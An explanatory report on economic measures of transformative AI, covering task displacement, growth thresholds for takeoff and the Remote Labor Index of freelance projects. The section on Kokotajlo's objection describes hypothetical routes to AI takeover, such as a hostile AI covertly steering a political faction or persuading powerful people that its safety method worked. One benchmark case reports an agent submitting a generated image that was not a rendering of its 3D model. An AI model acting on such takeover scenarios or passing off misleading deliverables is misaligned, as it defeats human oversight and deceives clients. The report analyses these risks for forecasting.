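# Economic indicators of transformative AI: the share of human work displaced and the rate of economic growth

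## Tasks, output and the economic definition of transformative AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes the economy at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. The term is defined by this effect, regardless of how the AI works, whether it resembles a human mind, or whether it can do everything a person can. Economic statistics can therefore help determine whether such AI has arrived. The most important measures are how much human work AI has taken over and how fast economic output grows.

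Neither the share of human work displaced nor the rate of economic growth has moved much so far, although AI systems have improved quickly and more people use them every month. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) point out in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that this is consistent with two opposite possibilities. AI's economic effects may be modest and stay modest, or the economy may be at the very beginning of an enormous change whose early effects are small.

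### Where the definition came from

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker that has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) considered how large the impact of AI could conceivably be by asking which developments in history were the most significant. He chose the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and defined transformative AI, roughly, as AI that brings about a transition at least as large. He wanted a label that set aside debates about machine consciousness and was broad enough to include a system with superhuman ability in a few important fields, such as biology, and little ability elsewhere.

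Because "comparable to the Industrial Revolution" leaves a lot to judgement, Karnofsky added a more detailed definition, which AI can meet in any of several ways. It could do all the work of human scientists in developing another world-changing technology, or be central to surveillance or weaponry that itself drives the transition. The most important criterion for economic measurement is that AI could perform, unaided and at roughly human cost, the tasks that made up most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or those that account for more than half of world wages.

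That wage condition is about what AI *can* do, whereas the comparison with the Industrial Revolution is about what *happens*. Karnofsky thought that AI which met the detailed definition would quite likely meet the rough one too, but he conceded that neither strictly implies the other. Most of the trouble with economic indicators of AI lives in that gap. (There is a smaller gap as well. A surveillance technology could remake the world and leave economic output about where it was, in which case no growth statistic would catch it.)

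The definition also requires a larger change than people tend to assume. In *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"*, Muehlhauser (2019) complained that most readers misunderstood it, partly because talk of a "fourth industrial revolution" usually refers to something much smaller. To show the scale he meant, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. They changed far more after the original Industrial Revolution than after the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution or the two world wars.

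Later definitions add how fast the change happens and the mechanism behind it. *Tracking the economic singularity*, a web page that the Stanford Digital Economy Lab updates monthly in 2026, defines transformative AI as causing an economic change at least as large as the Industrial Revolution in a small fraction of the time. Its main example is an economy in which the need for labour no longer limits output. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) defines AI as transformative once it makes capital (machines, computers, software) a close enough substitute for labour that capital alone can drive growth. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, quantified the effect as a tenfold acceleration of world growth.

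### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Economists who study automation mostly count tasks rather than jobs, the unit used in employment statistics. A task is a type of work within a job, such as reviewing a contract. On this view, a job is a bundle of tasks, and a new machine may take over some of them, speed up others and create a few new ones.

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, Zeira (1998) built a growth model around inventions that save labour but require more capital. In the model, only countries with high productivity adopt these inventions, because elsewhere they work but are not profitable to use. Likewise, using AI for a task is not profitable wherever a person is still cheaper.

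In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) took a "machine's-eye" view of work, asking whether a computer could perform each task. At the time, computers could perform routine tasks, which a programmer can write out as explicit rules, but not most others. A cash machine took over much of a bank teller's work, but it couldn't verify a signature or make polite conversation. Their examples of tasks computers couldn't do, such as driving through city traffic and reading the scrawl on a cheque, are now dated, but researchers still use the method of assessing work task by task.

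Autor and his co-authors combined official descriptions of American occupations with census and survey data from 1960 to 1998. They found that from the 1970s on, routine work shrank and analytical and interactive work grew, mostly in the industries that computerised fastest. These shifts explained about 60% of the rise in demand for college-educated workers between 1970 and 1998, and almost half of that contribution came from changes within occupations. This matters for measuring AI's effects because counting the workers in each occupation would have missed those changes.

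Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, weigh automation, which displaces labour from some tasks, against the creation of new tasks in which people have the advantage, which they call reinstatement. They attribute the slower growth of employment over the preceding three decades to faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth. By their estimates, as Korinek and colleagues summarise them, new tasks roughly kept pace with automated ones from 1947 to 1987, then appeared at about half the rate of automation until 2017.

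### From what AI could do to work that people lose

Tracing how AI capability leads to lost work also requires distinguishing a task from an instance of that task. Reviewing contracts is a task, and each review of a single contract is an instance. Employers adopt AI instance by instance, so in the same week an office can put some contracts through an AI system and not others.

The table gives invented numbers for a hypothetical office of 25 insurance claims handlers who together work 1,000 hours a week. It measures work by the hours it took before AI.

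| Share | What it counts | Hours out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible share | Tasks that current AI could do to a stated standard | 600 |
| Affected share | Tasks on which people use AI to a significant degree, even if only in some instances | 400 |
| Used share | Instances that people or firms actually do with AI | 100 |
| Automated share | Instances that AI does outright, without a worker | 50 |
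| Displaced share | The automated share minus new tasks for people | 30 |

Suppose that AI could read the claim files, check them against the policy and draft the letters as well as an average handler, tasks that take 600 hours. It can't inspect a flooded basement, and the office doesn't want it to phone someone whose house has burned down. Nobody has connected it to the policy database yet, so the office uses it only for reading and letters, which take 400 hours. Because of old habits and awkward file formats, only a quarter of the files go through the AI, which accounts for 100 hours. A handler still reads and corrects every draft on half of those files, so the AI does only 50 hours of work outright. Customers then start to dispute the automated decisions, which creates 20 hours of new work.

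That leaves 30 hours, less than one person's work week, in an office where AI "can do 60% of the work". The manager will probably wait for someone to retire rather than fire anyone.

If the AI improved until it could do 900 of the 1,000 hours but nothing else changed, the displaced share would still be 3%. If instead the AI stayed the same but the office sent three quarters of its files and letters through it, nine tenths of them unattended, with no new tasks, the displaced hours would rise to 400 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 270, nine times as many as before. A long period of little change in employment figures is therefore weak evidence about what comes next.

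The displaced share doesn't count the time freed in the 50 hours where a handler works *with* the AI and presumably gets faster. Some of that time goes into doing more of the same work, because demand rises as the work gets cheaper. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, this extra work takes up about half of the time saved. The task no longer needs the rest of that labour, even though a person still does every instance.

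For the United States in mid-2026, Korinek and colleagues start from an affected share of 14% and assume that people use AI for 10% of the instances of those tasks, which gives a used share of 1.4%. Both inputs are uncertain. The 14% comes from late-2025 records of how people use Claude at work, with assistive use counted at half (Claude is the AI model of Anthropic, whose institute published the paper). The 10% is a judgement based on the 18% of firms that told the Census Bureau they used AI. The economists lowered that figure because a firm that uses AI does so on few tasks, and only some of the time.

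Beyond that point the paper relies on assumptions rather than measurements. Its mildest scenario assumes that half of AI use is automation and that one new task appears for every two that AI automates, which would put the displaced share today at 0.35%. Its most extreme scenario assumes that nine tenths of use is automation and that no new tasks appear, which would put the share at 1.3%. Either figure would be hard to detect in national employment data. The feasibility ratings that the paper draws on range from about a fifth of all tasks to somewhat more than half.

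Karnofsky's wage condition is a threshold for the feasible share, and AI could cross it in a year when the displaced share was 1%. Two people who agreed on all the facts could then disagree about whether transformative AI had arrived, because they defined it differently.

### Output, productivity and the labour share

The other group of indicators comes from the national accounts, the official bookkeeping of what a country produces.

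Gross domestic product (GDP) is the value of the final goods and services a country produces in a year. "Final" means that a loaf of bread counts, but the flour the baker bought for it isn't counted a second time. Growth figures normally exclude inflation. Gross world product is the same sum for the whole world.

Labour productivity is output per hour worked. It rises both when workers get better tools and when machines replace workers.

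Total factor productivity (TFP) is the part of output growth that growth in labour and capital does not explain. Economists calculate it as a remainder:

TFP growth = output growth − (labour share × growth of labour) − (capital share × growth of capital)

The labour share in that formula is the part of national income that goes to workers, and the capital share is the rest. For the American economy without AI, Korinek and colleagues assume a labour share of 60%, with output and capital both growing at 2% a year and the labour force at 0.33%. Labour then contributes about 0.2 percentage points of the 2% output growth and capital contributes 0.8, which leaves TFP growth of about 1% a year.

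AI affects TFP and the labour share by different amounts. If a firm replaces $100 of wages with $95 of computing, only the $5 saving shows up in TFP, but the wage bill falls by the full $100 and the $95 goes to the owners of the machines. The labour share can therefore fall noticeably while productivity barely rises, which economists call "so-so automation". A falling labour share doesn't prove much by itself, though, because it has other causes. In the United States it fell by a little over four percentage points in the four decades after 1980, and nearly all of that decline came before chatbots were available.

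Economists have treated both the labour share and the growth rate of output per person as roughly constant over the long run. These are the "Kaldor facts", after Nicholas Kaldor, who identified them in 1957. Trammell and Korinek conclude that if AI fully automated production, growth would rise sharply and the labour share would fall towards zero. They add that constant growth is itself recent. World growth clearly accelerated at the Industrial Revolution, and they see no reason to insist that it can't accelerate again.

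### Doubling times, levels and growth rates

Growth rates are easier to grasp as doubling times. Output that grows at a rate *g* each year is (1 + *g*)^*T* times as large after *T* years. Setting this equal to 2 and solving for *T* gives a doubling time of ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*).

| Growth per year | Doubling time in years | Size after ten years (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 |
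| 10% | 7.3 | 2.6 |
| 19% | 4 | 5.7 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 |
| 100% | 1 | 1,024 |

The top row matches the past century in the United States, when income per person doubled about every 35 years. At 30% annual growth, income per person would double in less than three years.

A single year of fast growth can reflect either a one-time rise in the *level* of output or a lasting rise in its *growth rate*. Suppose an economy of size 100 would grow at 2% a year without AI. In the first case, AI raises output over five years to 10% above where it would otherwise have been, with no further gains. Growth runs at about 4% during those years, then returns to 2%. In the second case, AI raises growth to 4% and it stays there. Growth in year three is about the same in both cases, but after fifty years the economy reaches 296 in the first and 711 in the second, compared with 269 without AI.

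Most of the economic gains from AI are one-time gains. AI makes some tasks cheaper, firms adopt it, and once they all have, the gain is complete. Growth stays high only while AI keeps taking on more tasks or getting cheaper at the ones it already does. Even AI's help with research can produce only a one-time gain. In the model of Korinek and colleagues, new ideas get harder to find as the stock of ideas grows, so a one-time increase in research effort raises the level of technology, but growth eventually returns to its old rate.

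A lasting rise needs something that feeds on itself, and the obvious candidate is machines that build machines. Capital piles up as output grows, and workers don't, which is why labour holds growth back today. Trammell and Korinek work out what happens when machines can replace labour throughout production and only natural resources remain scarce. With a fixed population, long-run growth settles at

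output growth = TFP growth / (1 − capital share)

With total factor productivity growth of 1% a year and a capital share of one third, output grows 1.5% a year. If the capital share rises to 95%, leaving 5% for land and other natural resources, output grows 20% a year with the same productivity growth.

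## World output doubling times and the share of tasks AI could do

The first threshold AI forecasters set was growth of about 20% a year. They wanted to date "takeoff", the passage of AI from a small influence on the world to an overwhelming one, and to say whether it would be fast or slow. Earlier writers mostly classified takeoff by how long it would last. The research group AI Impacts traces that usage to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, in which a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. But nobody had settled exactly what had to happen in that time. Forecasters then tried to define it, first by the growth of world output and later by the share of tasks that AI could do.

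### Christiano's and Cotra's growth thresholds

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed that a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year doubling begins. Likewise, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling. He reasoned that years before anyone builds AI that can make the world economy grow 100% a year, somebody will have built weaker AI that can make it grow by perhaps 50%. He pictured even a slow takeoff as something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster.

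Ajeya Cotra defines transformative AI (TAI) as software that would accelerate world growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it was profitable. Daniel Kokotajlo, then a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, quotes this definition in *How does David Roodman's world GDP model translate to TAI timelines?* If such software arrived in year Y, Cotra added, the world economy would more than double by year Y + 4.

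World growth is far from either line. The International Monetary Fund's (IMF) latest forecast is 3.1% for 2026, down from 3.5% in 2025, and 3.4% for 2027, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). In December 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, forecast 3.2% for 2026 and 3.3% for both 2027 and 2028, according to The Business Times' *OECD lifts global growth forecasts as economy weathers energy shock*.

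| Pace | Growth per year | Multiple of the 2026 rate |
|---|---|---|
| IMF forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 1 |
| Output doubles in eight years | 9% | 3 |
| Output doubles in four years (Christiano's slow takeoff) | 19% | 6 |
| Tenfold acceleration (Cotra) | 31% | 10 |
| Output doubles in two years | 41% | 13 |
| Output doubles in one year | 100% | 32 |

Cotra's two statements don't quite match. Ten times a growth rate of 2% is 20%, which would slightly more than double the economy in four years, but ten times the current 3.1% is 31%, which would nearly triple it. The baseline also depends on how countries are weighted, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table that weights them by market exchange rates. These differences matter little while actual growth is around 3%.

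AI already contributes to that 3%, but largely as spending. IMF economists credit the AI boom with offsetting some of the damage from expensive oil and gas this year. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if the models that run in it never do anyone's job. The OECD thinks AI use could add 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points to annual productivity growth if it becomes wider and more intensive, according to Xinhua's *Global economic growth projected at 3.2 pct in 2026* (2026). Christiano's four-year doubling would require annual growth about 16 percentage points higher than it is now.

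The two proposals also differ in that only Christiano's can be checked against the output that statisticians record. Cotra's concerns what output would be if people used the software wherever it was profitable, which has never happened with any technology. AI could therefore be transformative by her definition while world growth stayed at 3%, because regulators, habits or a shortage of chips kept it out of use. Her threshold is expressed as a growth rate, but it measures what AI is capable of, as the feasible share does.

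### What the long history of output can show

For most of history, a growth rate of 3% would have sounded absurd, as 19% does now. David Roodman fitted a statistical model to estimates of gross world product that go back about ten thousand years. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, used Roodman's data to calculate successive doubling times for his *Takeoff speeds report* (2023). The table shows his results since 1100, with the equivalent annual growth rates.

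| Period | Doubling time in years | Growth per year | Speed-up over the previous period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1100–1500 | 539 | 0.13% | 2.0 |
| 1500–1820 | 223 | 0.31% | 2.4 |
| 1820–1870 | 83 | 0.8% | 2.7 |
| 1870–1913 | 33 | 2.1% | 2.5 |
| 1913–1940 | 31 | 2.3% | 1.1 |
| 1940–1962 | 26 | 2.7% | 1.2 |
| 1962–1977 | 15 | 4.7% | 1.7 |
| 1977–2000 | 23 | 3.1% | 0.7 |
| 2000–2019 | 19 | 3.7% | 1.2 |

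For eight centuries, growth more than doubled from each period to the next. If that pattern continued, output would become infinite on a definite date. For example, if one doubling of output takes 24 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take 24 + 12 + 6 + 3 + … years, so infinitely many fit within 48 years. Roodman's median projection reaches infinity in 2047. Output can't become infinite, so the equation must stop describing the economy by then.

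Kokotajlo used a ruler to read Roodman's chart and work out what it implied for Cotra's threshold. On the median path, world output reaches ten times its 2019 level in about 2040, and the last doubling before that starts in about 2037, which would put transformative AI in 2037. Output becomes near-infinite by 2037 in about a tenth of the simulated paths, and by 2040 in about a fifth. From this he inferred, "perhaps-too-hastily", a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2027 and a 20% chance by 2030.

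He advised against relying on any of these dates. Growth before 1970 was faster than the model would have predicted, and growth since then has been slower. Each additional decade of data makes the predicted singularity later. The model also contains no information about AI. It is useful as a reply to people who dismiss a large acceleration as unprecedented, since several have happened.

Davidson used the speed-up column to generalise Christiano's test. If doubling times went from 24 years to 8, then 2, then 1, the ratios would be 3, 4 and 2. He calls ratios of 4 or more a fast takeoff and ratios of 2 or less a slow one. In 2017 Christiano guessed a ratio of about 2. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of 3 or 4 and then somewhat less than 2, but put the chance of a ratio above 8 at more than 20%. No ratio in the table is close to 8, although AI Impacts found a plausible ratio above 4 around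 the beginning of agriculture.

### Kokotajlo's objection

These forecasters care whether takeoff is slow or fast mostly because it affects what people could still do about it. Kokotajlo started from this concern when he objected to growth thresholds in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020). He focused on the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. This could happen when someone deploys a system whose aims conflict with human interests, when that system's training ends, or years earlier.

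Kokotajlo argued that faster growth and the point of no return would both be effects of advances in AI. Each requires certain capabilities and then time for those capabilities to take effect, so the two will happen at different times unless the capabilities are closely related and the delays are similar. He put the burden of proof on anyone who expects them to coincide, and wrote that predicting AI from GDP trends is like predicting fossil fuel consumption from global temperatures.

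He then described several ways the point of no return could come first. New capabilities tend to appear first in systems that are very expensive to run. Such a system can't replace ordinary workers until it costs less than they do, but a single copy that costs a million dollars a day could control a political faction from behind the scenes. Speeding up the world economy probably takes years, because it requires designing products, building factories and displacing established firms. Seizing power can be faster, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. The skills needed for politics or war may also be easier to develop than those needed to do a large part of the world's work.

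If the method meant to make an AI safe had failed, a hostile AI might not have to conquer anything. It would only have to convince powerful people that the method had worked, and some of them would probably think so already. In 2020 the AI's opposition, as Kokotajlo put it, was a tiny group of researchers who wrote blog posts.

In other scenarios, people do the damage. A company or government that dismisses the risk could use its own AI to win the argument. Persuasion tools could harm public reasoning so badly that nobody can agree on a response. Rival powers could keep their best systems secret, so the technology would exist but never reach the market. Someone could also use AI to cause a catastrophe. He thought dozens of actors could already cause one, while none could speed up world growth.

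The remaining scenarios depend on how fast AI improves. If AI gains the important skills at the same time, it goes from doing little to doing everything before output can respond. If research tools improve quickly enough, a later generation of technology may cause the point of no return before an earlier one has had time to raise growth above 3%.

Kokotajlo's historical precedent was European colonialism. By 1700 European powers ruled most of the Americas, the Philippines and the East Indies, and dominated the oceans. World economic growth didn't speed up much until about 1850, so watching world output would have given the people they conquered little warning.

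These arguments show that the point of no return can come before growth speeds up. Kokotajlo claimed no certainty beyond that, and allowed that it might also coincide with faster growth or come years after it. Much of his case rests on there being many scenarios, some of which overlap. But even a modest chance that growth would speed up too late is a serious defect in using world output as an alarm.

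Kokotajlo also argued that growth is a bad measure of the *speed* of takeoff. A human-level AI might be so large that an hour of its thinking costs $10,000. It could neutralise its opposition quickly but be too expensive to transform the economy, so world output would double over four years before it first doubled in a single year. Christiano's test would classify this as a slow takeoff, although people would have had hardly any time to react. Kokotajlo preferred to ask what the period before the point of no return was like: whether smaller failures gave warning, whether people took the risk seriously, how varied the AI systems were, how many projects were at the frontier, and how strange the world had become. These conditions are closer to what he cared about, but statistical offices don't publish data on them.

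### The replies

The colonial precedent drew the most detailed criticism. One commenter thought European growth was already extraordinary by 1700, using population as a rough proxy for output. Britain's population grew 0.14% a year from 1000 to 1500, then 0.39% a year until 1700. Even 0.14% was fast by earlier standards. If the world's population had grown at that rate from 5000 BC to AD 1000, it would have increased about 4,000-fold, but the usual estimates are closer to 50-fold. If so, an observer with good figures for the right country would have had some warning.

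Kokotajlo had used estimates for the whole world, in which 1700 was the first date when a change in the pace of growth looked clear. He agreed that the output of the most advanced countries is a better measure than world output, since faster growth would presumably begin in a few places. He also came to think the Industrial Revolution supported his argument less than he had believed. His other arguments still apply when output is measured in the leading country, because a point of no return could come before faster growth there too.

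Watching the leading country's growth is still clearly better than watching world growth. If an economy that produces a quarter of world output grew by 19% while the rest grew by 3%, world growth would be only 7%. The IMF forecasts US growth of 2.3% in both 2026 and 2027, so for now the leading country is no closer to the threshold than the world is.

Another objection was that AI has many more ways to be economically useful than to cause a point of no return, so growth should accelerate somewhat before that point. Kokotajlo replied that accelerating growth requires automating an unusually large fraction of human tasks, perhaps 30%, and that AI able to do 30% of tasks might well be able to do the few that matter for a takeover.

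He was more receptive to using the market value of leading AI companies, which he thought was significantly better than world output. Investors can respond to an expected change years before it happens, but they also respond to many other things. On the day the IMF released its October 2026 forecast, AI-related shares fell across Asia and South Korea's main index closed 5.5% lower, as The Korea Times reported, though it's very unlikely that AI had become less capable overnight.

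Christiano wasn't persuaded either. In a review he later added to his LessWrong essay, *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, Kokotajlo reports that Christiano still expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return. Christiano argued that AI products have much shorter development cycles than earlier products, so firms could deploy one and speed up the economy in the months or years before a substantially better version appeared. The two disagree about how long adoption takes compared with the gap between one generation of AI and the next.

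The post *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* points out that AI could improve gradually and still not produce the four-year doubling in Christiano's test, because AI's output might be too small to notice until shortly before it overtook the rest of the economy.

One reply in the comments to *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case where AI is a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. If human output is 1 and AI output triples every year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is also 1, because the total then grows from 1 + 1 = 2 to 1 + 3 = 4 in a year. Four years earlier, AI output was 1/81 and the total was barely above 1. The economy therefore roughly doubled in those four years from AI alone, and ordinary growth makes up the difference, so the takeoff is slow by Christiano's test.

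If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, the first one-year doubling of total output begins when AI output is an eighth of human output, because 1 + 1.25 is twice 1 + 0.125. Over the preceding four years, the whole economy grows by little more than a quarter, including ordinary growth of 3.1% a year. No four-year doubling is therefore completed before the one-year doubling begins, even though AI improves smoothly throughout. With perfect substitution, the threshold for this outcome is AI output growing a little more than threefold a year.

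### Davidson's measure: from 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks

Davidson accepted much of this criticism. He thought GDP was a useful measure of AI's impact because it is correlated with military power and technological progress, but he noted that economic signs may appear only long after dangerous capabilities do. His summary for Open Philanthropy therefore forecasts how many years will pass between the time when AI could readily automate a fifth of all cognitive tasks and the time when it could do the same for every one of them.

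A cognitive task is any part of work that the brain does or that someone could in principle do remotely. A plumber does cognitive tasks when working out where a leak is coming from and deciding what to do next, but not when turning the wrench. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to do the necessary engineering and reorganisation, and could finish within a year if they made it a priority. "Automate" also requires enough computer chips to replace everyone who does the task. If people write a billion emails a day, AI that writes perfect emails doesn't meet the standard until it can write more than a billion a day.

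Davidson weights tasks by pay in 2020:

weight of a task = what all workers earn while doing it / what all workers earn

Davidson's measure is the share of cognitive tasks that AI could do, with a demanding standard for counting AI as ready to do them. It weights each task by the wages paid for the time spent on it. An accountant who earns $40 an hour and spends five hours a week checking invoices adds $200 a week to the weight of that task, as does a clerk who earns $20 an hour and spends ten hours a week on it.

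He admits that 20% is a fairly arbitrary starting point. A few isolated successes, such as self-driving vehicles, could account for 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the world. He estimates that AI at the 20% point could add about $10 trillion a year to world output, which is 20% of the roughly half of the $100 trillion world GDP that went to workers.

Davidson's best guess was that training AI able to do all cognitive tasks takes 10,000 times as much "effective compute" as training AI able to do 20% of them. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the software, so software that is ten times as efficient counts the same as ten times as many calculations.

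Davidson acknowledged that the evidence for that number is thin. OpenAI trained GPT-3 with roughly 300 times as much compute as GPT-2, and he guessed that going from 20% of tasks to all of them might take two more jumps of that size, or about 100,000 times as much compute. Differences in human brain size and IQ, extrapolated "heroically", suggest only about 100 times. The tasks within a job are also interdependent, which makes it hard to hand over only some of them, so AI that could take over 20% of tasks without much reorganisation might be nearly good enough to do the rest. On the other hand, AI may have large advantages over people in some tasks and none in others, so it might reach 20% early and then stall. Davidson considered anything from 10 times to 100 million times plausible.

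He then estimated how long this gap would take to close. If training runs gained about half a power of ten a year from human investment alone, closing a gap of four powers of ten would take eight years. Further delays in his Full Takeoff Model extend this to about twelve. But AI also does some of the research that improves chips and software, and raises the output that pays for them. This feedback shortens the estimate to about five years.

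He then ran the model many times with inputs drawn from ranges of plausible values, which lowered the median to about three years. It fell partly because large gaps are impossible in runs where full automation is relatively easy, and partly because AI may automate AI research sooner than the rest of the economy. Finally, he adjusted the results for what the model leaves out, such as sudden jumps in capability and delays in training and deployment.

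| Percentile | Years from 20% to 100%, simulations | Years from 20% to 100%, Davidson's own estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10th | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20th | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50th | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80th | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90th | 12.5 | 20 |

Both columns assume that full automation is possible by 2100. Davidson puts a 10% probability on less than four months and another 10% on more than twenty years. His median for tasks in AI research is five years, because the measured period starts earlier for those tasks.

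A three-year interval leaves little room for Christiano's four-year doubling. That doubling could still happen if output began to accelerate well before AI could do 20% of tasks, or if a shortage of factories and machines delayed the one-year doubling after AI could do everything. Davidson expected some delay of this kind. He guessed that if the AI was aligned with human interests, regulation, resistance from workers who stood to lose, and justified caution would make actual deployment, from 20% to over 95% of economic tasks, take around ten years.

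### What each threshold would miss

In 2023 Davidson estimated from the size of the AI market that AI could readily automate less than 1% of cognitive tasks. The feasibility ratings that Korinek and colleagues used in 2026 start at about a fifth of all tasks, but they don't establish that the world has passed Davidson's starting point, because they only measure whether AI can do a task. "Readily" also requires that a firm could profitably reorganise around the AI within a year, and that there are enough chips to do all the work. According to Xinhua, the OECD found that most firms that have adopted AI have yet to reorganise their business processes, and that less than 10% of individuals use it every day. However, low use is weak evidence about what AI could do. Davidson says that his quantities aren't straightforwardly measurable, so the world may already have passed his starting point without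 anyone being able to tell.

His fixed list of tasks, weighted by 2020 pay, also leaves out work people have taken up since then. It counts physical automation, such as cheap robot hands, only where a robot also takes over the thinking.

The growth thresholds have the opposite weakness. Output is measurable, but AI could do a great deal of work before growth came near 19%. In Davidson's model, if AI actually took over 20% of tasks, world output would rise by between 25% and about 95%, depending on how much the remaining tasks limited the gain. Spread over four years and added to ordinary growth of 3.1%, that is between 9% and 22% a year. At the lower end, growth would still be too slow to meet Christiano's test, even though AI had taken over a fifth of paid cognitive work. Davidson also suggested measuring how long growth takes to rise from 5% to 20%. This would detect such a case, provided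 that recoveries from wars and disasters are excluded. By his count, annual world growth last exceeded 5% in 2006.

Neither threshold marks the point at which AI becomes dangerous. Kokotajlo thought that AI able to do 30% of human tasks might be enough for a point of no return. Davidson expected that AI would be able to do more than 60% of cognitive tasks, and probably more than 85%, before it could disempower humanity. Even so, he gave about a 15% chance that AI would become able to disempower humanity while adding less than $3 trillion a year to world output, about 3% of the total.

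A growth threshold can also miss large, peaceful changes. The post *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of "slow takeoff"* considers a world where governments keep powerful AI out of housing and medicine, so it makes few people rich. It notes that GDP didn't track computers replacing typists, and asks which measure would have.

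## The share of paid freelance projects that AI can complete

A direct way to test what AI can do is to give it work that clients have already paid people for, then ask whether a client would accept the AI's version. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes such a test, run since October 2025 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests for AI developers. It measures the share of freelance projects that an AI agent, a model that works through many steps on a computer by itself, can complete as well as the professional did. The best result was 2.5% of the projects at launch and 15.8% in July 2026.

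### How the index works

The index consists of 240 projects in 23 fields, including architecture, product design, video animation, game development and data analysis. The freelancers who did them reported spending more than 6,000 hours and charging about $144,000 in total. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some took over 100 hours or cost over $10,000, which raises the averages to about 29 hours and $600.

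Most of the projects came from experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace. The researchers paid them an average of $41 for a sample of past work. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work, and the professional's finished product.

The researchers left out physical work, teamwork, anything that requires talking to the client, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. These exclusions probably make the index easier than remote work in general. But leaving out content writing, which they did because AI could already do many of those projects, makes the index harder. A score of 20% therefore wouldn't show that AI had reached Davidson's starting point of 20% of cognitive tasks.

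The agent receives the brief, the files and a list of file formats that the evaluators can open. Its instructions include "Do not ask any questions." It then works alone until it submits its finished files.

Three trained evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's, knowing which is which. They take the view of a reasonable client and choose one of three ratings:

1. The AI's work is worse, and the client would reject it.
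2. The AI's work meets the brief as well as the professional's, and the client would accept it.
3. The AI's work is acceptable and better than the professional's.

The majority decides, and the score follows from

automation rate = projects rated 2 or 3 / all projects

The best agent at launch was Manus, a commercial product, which succeeded on 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). Despite its name, the automation rate resembles the feasible share rather than the automated share, but it counts every project equally regardless of pay. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720, or 1.2% of the total value.

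Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that their judgments were reliable, because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers' own checks are better evidence. They re-examined every success and found no wrongly rejected work in a random sample of 50 comparisons. However, a sample that size can only rule out a wrongful rejection rate above about 6%, more than twice the top score at launch.

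### What the agents get wrong

One client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval "marquise" stone instead of a rectangular one, and asked for a 3D model and realistic images of it in rose and yellow gold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* shows three AI models' attempts beside the professional's. Claude Fable 5's ring is much better than those by earlier models, but the prongs that hold the stone are crudely rounded, and a client would still reject it.

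Another client supplied a scanned property plan, photographs and measurements, and asked for a floor plan with dimensions, some furniture layouts and realistic images of a redesigned bathroom. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make the attractive bathroom picture it submitted, but its 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. An evaluator had to open the model to discover that the picture wasn't a rendering of it.

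This kind of failure also makes it hard to replace the human evaluators with AI. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it to match human ratings of older models. The judge then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while human evaluators scored it at 6.3%. It ranked the models in roughly the right order, so it could help track progress, but an index that relied on it would have shown a large jump in capability that hadn't happened.

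At launch, Mazeika and colleagues sorted the problems evaluators found into overlapping categories. About 46% of the AI deliverables were of poor quality, 36% were incomplete, 18% included corrupted or unusable files, and 15% were inconsistent. One agent submitted an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and in another project a house looked different from one view to the next. The agents succeeded mostly at audio, image and text work, such as sound effects for a retro video game, logos, reports and interactive charts.

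Because each project succeeds or fails as a whole, the index can understate how many of the individual tasks AI could do. Suppose a project has ten parts, all of which must be right, and the AI has an independent 83% chance of getting each one right. It would complete only 16% of such projects (0.83^10). If its chance on each part rose to 93%, it would complete 48%, so a modest improvement in the AI could triple the automation rate.

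### From 2.5% to 15.8%

The table shows the best score at launch, the best score in February 2026 and the three scores published in July. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from the number of successes.

| Agent | Date | Automation rate | Successes out of 240 | Rough range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 | 1–5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% | 10 | 2–7% |
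| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 | 4–10% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 | 5–13% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 | 12–21% |

These results don't cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, which came out in September.

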